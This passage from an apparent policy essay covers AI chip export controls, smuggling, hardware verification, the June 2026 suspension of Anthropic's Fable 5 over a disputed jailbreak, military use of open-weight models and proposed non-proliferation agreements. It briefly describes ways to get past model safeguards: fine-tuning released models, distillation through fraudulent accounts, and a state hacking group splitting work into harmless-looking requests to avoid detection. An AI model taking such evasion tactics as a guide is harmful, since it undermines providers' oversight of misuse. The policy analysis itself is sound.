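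The reported cases of suspected smuggling alone involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed many of them on to China. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Missing chips do not prove smuggling, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations.

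Smugglers' methods are often simple. CNAS describes shipments labelled as tea or toys, and found 132 listings for restricted chips on three online marketplaces in China, where selling them is legal. In testimony to Congress, the American analyst Gregory Allen cited a report that smugglers who expected an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. The profits from just three reported cases were more than double what the Commerce bureau spent enforcing export controls in a year.

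Trade statistics can also help detect smuggling, much as the OPCW compares records of chemical sales. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. When chemical trade figures differ, the OPCW can ask both governments to reconcile them because both have joined its treaty. The United States can ask Malaysia to reconcile its server figures, but China has no duty to help enforce a rule aimed at it.

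### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time remotely in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan. American rules generally permitted this until November 2026, and it probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports rented capacity of about one million H100-equivalents for 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

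Chinese companies may also have bought chips for data centres they owned abroad. A 2023 rule required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went. The diffusion rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, and when the government stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, some sellers may have assumed that the requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reports concern that subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's newest chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce bureau announced that the requirement had applied all along. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* adds that data centres with unlicensed chips could keep using them for the time being.

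BIS (2026) says the November 2026 rule on renting chips is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. A Malaysian data centre that rented 1,000 H100s to a company from Shenzhen would exceed the limit. Linked data centres count as one, which prevents an operator from splitting a large job among small sites. Without that provision, China could still rent a million H100s from about 1,300 separate sites.

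The rule also covers chips already sold. If their owner starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs a licence even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about these older arrangements contestable. In effect, the United States now claims authority over a contract between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one for work on machines the Malaysian company owns. Malaysia has a stronger complaint about this than about a refused sale, because its own law permits the contract.

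Enforcement will depend on whether data centres know their customers. The rule applies only if a supplier knows about the use, and a Chinese company could rent through a front company registered elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that without customer checks the US government could not know how China was using computing power, even if it did not want to stop that use.

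There is also an argument for leaving some chip rentals unrestricted. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, have recommended renting chips to China rather than selling them. A rented chip stays in a country that may let Americans inspect it, and its owner can cut the customer off. Neither is possible once a chip is in China.

### How far behind Huawei is

Satellite images give some idea of what the controls have achieved. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on four buildings to work out how much power the computers inside could draw, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. A plume of water vapour and the blur of moving fans suggested that buildings were running.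 They estimated the computing power at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought about eight times as much computing power into China as Horinger contains.

China isn't short of electricity or land, so chips are the likely limit on its computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia, and its main chip to have about one-seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore have roughly 25 times less computing power to sell. This is largely because the restriction on lithography machines keeps SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from packing transistors as tightly as TSMC can. Huawei compensates by wiring thousands of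 weaker chips into one system, but Somala and Bye think it will stay about four years behind Nvidia, and they doubt that Chinese lithography machines will replace the restricted ones before 2030.

These figures are good evidence that the controls have held back China's total computing power, but much weaker evidence that they have held back its armed forces. A state with even a tenth of the world's AI chips can set aside a few thousand for a targeting or planning system, and would presumably supply its army before its internet companies. A shortage hurts the military mainly by slowing the civilian companies whose best models it might later adopt, or by making it too expensive to run large models throughout the armed forces. American officials have good reasons to care about both effects, but the controls burden civilians first.

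### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, argue that refusing to sell chips to China creates a protected market for Huawei. There is some evidence for this. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips, because Nvidia's were better and easier to program. By September 2026, however, Huawei had so many orders at home that it shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has also made models that run on Huawei's chips. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, but every company that adapts its software to Huawei's chips makes it easier for the next one to switch.

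Defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace American chips. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018, a year before the United States blacklisted the company and four years before the first general controls on AI chips. When the United States allowed H20 sales to China again in 2025, China restricted them, which suggests it wanted more than a reliable supply of foreign chips. On this view, more American sales would have given Chinese companies better models in the meantime without ending the drive for substitutes.

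Both arguments can be partly right, because denying China chips increases demand for Huawei's, while denying it lithography machines limits how many Huawei can supply. In 2026 supply limited Huawei more than demand did, so the machine controls probably slowed the switch to its chips more than the chip controls sped it up. This could change if China learned to make the machines. The earlier restrictions may also have persuaded Beijing that relying on American chips was dangerous, in which case they partly caused its refusal of the H20. Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls.

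Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) reports a warning from Polish industry experts that the diffusion rule's caps might drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Because of Huawei's shortage, those suppliers had little to offer as of late 2026. Excluded states therefore had less choice than states refused American drones, which could buy from China or Turkey, and exclusion is harder to bear without an alternative supplier.

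### Counting and locating chips

Chips are the easiest part of military AI for outsiders to count. Companies publish sales figures, customs offices record imports, and large data centres are visible from space. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate each country's share of chip imports. There is less evidence about Huawei's chips, because they may go from a factory to a data centre without crossing a border. Even for Horinger, a site Huawei has advertised, the 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. When Chinese buyers switch from Nvidia to Huawei, they leave the supply chain that foreigners can track.

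CNAS proposes making chips whose location can be verified remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 3,000 km in ten milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer within that time, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer proves little, since the network may be busy, but a shipment of chips that never answers quickly would justify a visit. Copying a chip's serial number would not defeat the test, because the key is inside the chip. CNAS suggests the US government could make periodic proof of location a condition of importing chips.

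This condition would give the supplier evidence, but no one would gain the right to enter a building. Members of the nuclear and chemical treaties have agreed to let inspectors in. Under a unilateral control, American officials can visit a foreign data centre only if its owner and the host government allow it, so much of the checking falls to the seller. Nvidia, for example, made the count that exposed the gap at Megaspeed. If Malaysia refuses a visit, the United States can stop further sales, but that does nothing about chips already delivered. The threat of stopping sales gives China no reason to accept a visit, because it has already been refused the chips.

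### Chips that prove what they are doing

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal how it is being used. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic puzzle and check whether they answer in time. A chip that misses the deadline may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing else about its work. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds to each AI chip a small separate processor that can certify what the chip has done or block it from breaking agreed rules. A buyer could then show, without revealing its data or software, that it had not trained a forbidden model. This would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspection reveals too many other secrets.

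Rivals would have to trust the added processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that rival states design it together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Representatives of each side would watch production. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, including older chips without the added processor.

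Aarne and Petrie also suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 100 altered devices, it would be under 10%. The test is fairly good at detecting a secret training run, which needs many devices, but they acknowledge that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Random tests would almost never catch a single device.

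China has already shown some distrust of American chips. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. A government that suspects foreign chips of reporting their location is unlikely to accept chips that also report what they are computing, unless it helped design the mechanism and gets something valuable in return. The most obvious offer is access to better chips than China can make, but this will become less valuable as Huawei's chips improve.

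## Controls on AI models and on access to them

A state that can't get enough chips to train a leading AI model may still be able to use one someone else trained. It can obtain a copy of the model's weights, or send requests over the internet to a model that stays on its owner's machines. These two kinds of access call for different controls, because an owner can cut off a connection but can't take back a copy.

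### Copies and connections

An owner who hosts a model can record each request, refuse it or close the customer's account. A customer who has the weights can run the model without the owner, on a computer with no internet connection, where nobody else can see what it does. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that users can bypass a released model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new material).

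Users can extract a lot from a hosted model even if its weights stay secret. An analysis in Just Security describes a hypothetical user in a restricted country who tries to get an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. If the user succeeds, closing the account won't retrieve the code. Users can also collect a very large number of answers and train a second model to imitate them, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

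### Export rules for intrusion software

Governments had tried to control dangerous software before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, with 42 members, including Russia but not China. In December 2013 it added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's defences to take data or run someone else's commands. European companies had been selling such spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

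The entry covered the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It left the software itself uncontrolled, since otherwise anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might have needed a licence. Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a software flaw often writes a short program to prove it is real, then sends that program to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under the 2013 wording, sending it abroad could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. When the United States proposed its own version of the rule in 2015, Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences.

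The American government shelved its draft and reopened talks with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber attacks. American rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

The Wassenaar entry gave governments legal power over spyware companies' exports. In 2016 Italy revoked the broad export licence of the Milan company Hacking Team. But a licence requirement stops only the sales that the licensing government chooses to refuse. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists although it is not a member, licensed the sale of the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

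### The 2025 control on model weights

The American diffusion rule of January 2025, better known for its chip quotas, also put model weights on the US export control list. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 30,000 H100 chips about three months at 40% of their peak speed. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

A company could therefore publish its weights for anyone to use, including the Chinese army, but would have needed a licence to send the same file privately to a Polish company. This made some sense because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training usually wants to keep its weights secret, so the control would mostly have helped companies protect weights they were already protecting.

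The control ended with the rest of the rule in May 2025. Rozenshtein (2026) concludes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the United States first enforced export controls on access to an AI model in June 2026.

### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the model identified thousands of vulnerabilities. Anthropic limited a preview to about 200 organisations, including the US government.

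On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order limits this access to 30 days; Lawfare reports that a draft had proposed 90. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the section authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

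A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. The model was of the same class as Mythos, with added safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, wherever they were. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

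The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The Wassenaar members had faced the same difficulty, because repairing software and attacking it both begin with looking for flaws.

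Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government had been fighting the company since February over limits on military use. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that even if the government was right about the jailbreak, it had no trusted, standard process for judging the claim.

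Access returned in stages. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reports the first approvals, which Anthropic announced on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

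OpenAI received no such letter, but on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". Wider release followed government approval on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says this is effectively licensing, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

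In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order required, but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) pointed out in October that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

### Whether a reply is an export

Export law fits model weights much better than hosted access, because weights are a file that a company can send abroad. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". But a person who uses a hosted model never sees its weights or source code.

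Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such use counts as an export. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that a release must reveal the underlying technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could answer that distillation lets users extract the technology from the model's replies. However, the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

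Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some individual replies, such as instructions for a cyber weapon, are themselves controlled technology. This would justify blocking those replies, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if the company's filters couldn't stop such replies, which was in dispute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't plainly cover it.

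The letter also applied more broadly than the rule it cited. That rule concerns military-intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

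### Who kept access

| | June 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Dragos and Cisco, American companies with the Mythos preview** | Kept the preview after 12 June | |
| **ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency** | Cut off | Testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| **Selected American organisations** | Lost Mythos 5, then regained it from 26 June | |
| **Fable 5 customers in all countries** | Lost access on 12 June | Access restored from 1 July |
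| **OpenAI's chosen partners, reportedly American companies** | Received GPT-5.6 on 26 June | Government cleared wide release on 8 July |

ENISA's case shows most clearly how the order treated allies. The agency helps EU countries defend their networks, and Mythos is useful for that work because it finds software flaws. Nobody had accused ENISA of misusing the model, but it lost access under an order that did not distinguish a European public agency from a Chinese intelligence service, while some American companies kept their access.

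The European Commission was restrained in public. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for the new access to Mythos granted to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models. European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, but according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* they didn't discuss the order there.

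Governments' plans for building AI may be more informative than their statements. RUSI describes a British coalition, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, that intends to build a "fully sovereign" leading model, and an EU package to expand European computing infrastructure. There were other reasons for both plans, and RUSI doubts that full independence is achievable. But the cut-off showed that an ally could lose access to a leading model overnight, which gave the plans' supporters a strong argument. Other governments rely on models they can download. Singapore's national programme, for example, builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

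### Open-weight models in armed forces

There is plenty of evidence that armed forces use open-weight models, but it mostly concerns research and purchasing. The best-known early case is ChatBIT. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described using about 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt Meta's Llama 2 to answer military questions. Reuters reported on the paper that November and noted that the researchers did not specify whether anyone had put the system into service. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorised, but it had no way to stop it.

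By 2025 Chinese models had largely taken Llama's place. In October of that year Reuters published a review of hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records. These are its main findings on DeepSeek's models, with what each rests on:

- **A military vehicle.** The state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, which can drive itself on support missions at 50 km/h, and promoted it as powered by DeepSeek. A manufacturer's display is good evidence that the vehicle exists, but not that soldiers use it.
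- **Army purchases.** A dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek, and one mentioned Qwen. A tender shows what an armed force wants to buy, though not what it received.
- **Drone swarms.** Beihang University, which does military aviation research, filed a patent on using DeepSeek to help swarms choose among small, slow targets. Inventors patent many things that nobody builds.
- **Battle planning.** Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The figure comes from the developers and measures speed, not whether the assessments were any good.

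An American official gave Reuters a higher count in June 2025, saying that procurement records for China's army and arms industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters couldn't verify this. The tenders are the strongest evidence, because a military has little reason to invite bids for software it doesn't intend to use. How well any of these systems works in the field is unknown.

American forces use open-weight models too. Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, and the Pentagon also uses Nvidia's Nemotron. An armed force has good reasons to prefer a downloaded model even when it can afford a hosted one. It can run the model on a secret network and train it on classified data, and no supplier can withdraw it during a war.

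### How many states could be holders

Running a downloaded model takes little equipment. The full version of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters stored at about one byte each, so it needs roughly 671 gigabytes of memory. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes. The Llama model behind ChatBIT had 13 billion parameters and fits on one good graphics card. Nearly every government can buy or rent such machines, and so can many armed groups.

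Nearly every state could therefore have any capability that an open-weight model provides. The argument that fewer holders make cheating easier to catch fails here because it assumes that restrictions keep some states from getting the capability. Counting the holders is also hopeless, because a download looks like any other internet traffic. Scher describes AI systems as harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models on consumer hardware. One mechanism in his catalogue would restrict chips to running approved models, which might help with future data-centre chips but not with the computers people already own.

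To turn a general model into a military system, an army still needs suitable data, links to its sensors and weapons, and people who know how to use the result. Getting these takes time and leaves traces, such as the Chinese tenders. But the last steps happen inside the country, where a foreign supplier no longer supplies anything it could withhold.

Access controls keep the number of actors with a capability low only if the newest closed models have it and open models don't. RUSI reports that some open models now come close to the leading closed ones on tests of cyber skills, although the closed models remain better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw. It is also somewhat cautious about the common estimate that open models are months behind. If the gap is six months, perfect control of a closed model keeps its abilities scarce for about six months. The restrictions of June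 2026 lasted 19 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6, which may be long enough to patch some software but not to change who has military AI.

### Restricting models that anyone can download

In 2026 American officials considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press, some suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Lawfare reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". It also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits.

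An American export control can't stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing a model's weights. The US government could punish American companies that host or use the model, but the Chinese army would still have it. The government has more power over American developers, but its options there are also limited. A Just Security analysis points out that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

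Another objection is strategic. Most governments and universities will never be able to train a leading model from scratch, so they will build on whichever open models exist. Another contributor to Just Security expects these users to turn to Chinese models if American companies stop publishing theirs. Buyers of armed drones switched suppliers in the same way, but switching is easier with open-weight models because they are free and can be copied without limit.

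### What companies can see

The company that hosts a model does much of the checking on who uses it. Leading American developers refuse to serve China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies anywhere that are more than half owned by businesses from China or other unsupported countries. To enforce such rules, a company can check a customer's internet address, payment details and corporate records, but software can disguise an address, a reseller can pay on the customer's behalf, and a front company can register in Singapore.

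Nationality is harder to check than location. A Chinese student in Ohio has an American address and perhaps an American bank card, and the letter of 12 June covered that student too. The only reliable check would be to ask every user for identity documents, and Anthropic's models had hundreds of millions of users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they now need controls on users' nationality.

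Companies can learn more from what users ask. When Anthropic released Fable, it began keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and stop attacks. Monitoring had already exposed one operation in September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool and traced it to what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had automated most of an operation against about thirty targets. Its members had posed as security testers and divided the work into requests that looked harmless. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims, but the hackers had already broken into a few targets. If they had used a downloaded model, no company would have been able to notice.

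Military planning is harder to recognise than hacking. A request to schedule trucks, summarise a report or compare two aerial photographs looks much the same whether it comes from an army or a business. When a government runs a supplier's model on its own classified network, the supplier may see few or none of the requests. Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude therefore depended mainly on the contract, which is partly why the Pentagon's demand to remove those limits mattered so much.

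### Who decides for everyone else

Companies wrote most of these rules and can change them. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and a year later Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Meta decided that the American army could use Llama but the Chinese army could not. Foreign governments have no vote in these decisions, and usually neither do the people the weapons may be aimed at.

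Governments dislike this arrangement even when they want the companies' advice. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) cites a UN record of states' views that decisions on governing military AI "should remain the sole prerogative of states". SIPRI warns that formal control is not enough if officials depend on companies to explain the technology. States plan to discuss what they want from these talks in Geneva in 2027 and 2028.

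A government that takes over the decision is accountable to voters, but the American government is accountable only to American voters, and in June it decided for everybody. Outsiders couldn't examine the classified threshold, the evidence about the jailbreak or the later framework. Such secrecy counts heavily against the decision's legitimacy by Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval process "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the power to demand documents and test models under a published law, which companies and foreign governments can at least read and dispute.

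Anthropic didn't object to government control in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Such a process would have addressed much of Anthropic's complaint, but it would have helped ENISA less unless foreign users could also be heard.

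### The case for hosted access

Supporters of hosted access have a good reply to the complaint that non-proliferation keeps the benefits of AI for a few. A hospital in Brazil can use a leading model without Brazil buying a large data centre or the model's owner sending anyone the weights. The owner can also watch for misuse and cut off individual customers. Nuclear suppliers can't withdraw access as easily, because a reactor keeps making plutonium after its supplier has lost trust in the buyer. Some proposed treaties would offer hosted access in return for restraint.

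The same power to cut off access makes the offer less valuable to recipients. After a dispute with the United States, a country would still have the chips it had bought, but it could lose access to a rented model within hours. Microsoft has tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend their services. That commitment is serious, but in June Anthropic complied with a government order within hours, and the government backed down before any court ruled.

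Suppliers could make access more dependable by publishing the grounds for suspension, suspending only the users under suspicion and letting those users appeal. They would still need an exception for emergencies, which a government could abuse. Because of that risk, a cautious state would keep an open-weight model in reserve, accept that it is some months behind the leading models, and train its own people to adapt it. This is a sensible precaution for a hospital system, but it also gives the country's armed forces a model that no supplier can monitor or withdraw.

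## Proposed agreements to confine advanced AI to a few states

The United States can tighten, trade away or drop its controls on chips and models without other states' consent. Some researchers want a more lasting arrangement, in which a few states hold the most advanced AI and other states do not. Four such proposals differ in who may hold it, what outsiders lose and receive, how a state can join, and what happens to an outsider that builds its own. They mainly concern the largest general-purpose models and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built superintelligence, and no treaty has put any of these proposals into effect.

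### NPT+: a club of great powers

Emery‑Xu and colleagues call their proposal NPT+ because it adds norms of use to a non-proliferation regime like the nuclear one. A club of great powers would continue developing advanced AI in limited competition. They would agree on how to use the technology but would not have to cap their data centres. They might show each other their military doctrines, which a state can reveal without exposing its systems. States outside the club would give up the technology in exchange for economic help and, possibly, access to the club's models over the internet.

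Good conduct would not earn an excluded state the right to have advanced AI, because the agreement depends on few states having it. The penalty for building it anyway would depend on the great powers, which in the nuclear case protected states that complied and threatened those that did not.

One of the three obstacles Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect is erosion. AI has so many civilian uses that exclusion is expensive, and excluded states that get too little compensation will protest. Companies in member states will also want to sell to them. This pressure grows as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, CoCom, the West's strict controls on exports to the communist bloc, gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. A non-proliferation regime may therefore take more effort to maintain when people feel safer.

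Powerful states may also shirk their responsibilities. A great power has reasons to give military technology to its friends and overlook their violations, and a regime that relies on great powers for enforcement can't easily survive this. Great powers may also tire of maintaining the guarantees and threats that keep other states in line. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think that as the Cold War arrangements decay, states like Ukraine may seek such technologies for themselves. The remaining obstacle is that AI is difficult to monitor.

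The paper admits that its design could split the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and that there is "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system" if only some nations hold transformative AI. Sharing the economic benefits would soften the division. But a state may also fear falling behind its rivals, so it may need security guarantees as well as money. As the paper notes, small nations already depend on larger ones for AI because it is so expensive to develop. But a small state can hope to overcome a disadvantage in the market, whereas an agreement could make that disadvantage permanent.

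The states allowed to keep advanced AI could also remain dangerous to each other and to everyone else. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, another warhead added little, which made it easier to agree on cuts. But if every improvement in AI keeps bringing a large advantage, the states that have it will keep taking risks to improve it. Limiting the number of these states would then delay a disaster but probably not prevent it.

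### The Secure Chips Agreement: access for states that qualify

Belfield's "NPT for AI", which appeared online in July 2025, proposes making access to chips depend on membership in a Secure Chips Agreement. Participating states would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that followed the safeguards of a new International AI Agency, which would do for AI roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

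To qualify, a state would have to regulate its largest training runs. Companies would report planned runs, assess their risks, protect the resulting models from theft and share the results of safety tests. Auditors would check large data centres. A state that failed could comply later and ask for another assessment. Any state that met the standard could therefore hold advanced AI, whereas under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a state's status depends permanently on when it first tested a weapon.

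Only the few governments that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain would need to take part at first. Belfield would not restrict ordinary chips, and estimates that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips. A state could not evade the limits for long by stockpiling chips, since each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. Future chips might also need a regularly renewed electronic certificate, without which they would slow down or stop. A state that built advanced AI outside the rules would lose chips rather than be attacked.

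Belfield acknowledges that states could respond by smuggling chips, making their own or finding training methods that need fewer. The agreement might also look as unfair as the nuclear treaty, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to regulate before they can buy. China could see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way back to advanced chips, which American controls did not. This argument has been somewhat weaker since January 2026, when the United States began to consider some chip sales to China case by case.

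A more serious problem is who would judge compliance. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Published standards would give outsiders something to work towards, which Poland lacked under the American diffusion rule. But a state outside the alliance could reasonably doubt that the agency would judge it as fairly as its own members.

### Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by sabotage

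In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats rather than membership to restrain states. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it controls the result or loses control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. If every power expects this, none will dare to try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists between the AI superpowers.

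One non-proliferation proposal would keep advanced AI only from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, protect the weights of the most capable models, and encourage companies to detect and block malicious use. Other states would compete by making their own chips and adopting AI weapons.

A middle power could thus build its own AI until a stronger state decided that it was seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, but each state would still judge its rivals for itself, and no common body would decide which states were pariahs. Fujimoto and Benz define arms control as a diplomatic framework and cite MAIM as a prominent example for military AI. It is an odd example because a state can be subject to this kind of deterrence without agreeing to anything.

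Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. Without verification and a threat of force, they expect each side to suspect the other of secret work and continue its own, even under a treaty. They also reject a single government project to build superintelligence first, since rivals could see it by satellite and attack it before it succeeded.

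### A halt that binds members too

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that would bind members too, backed by verification and the threat of force. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Members would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. They would also ban research that made general AI more capable or cheaper to train, but they could keep using existing models.

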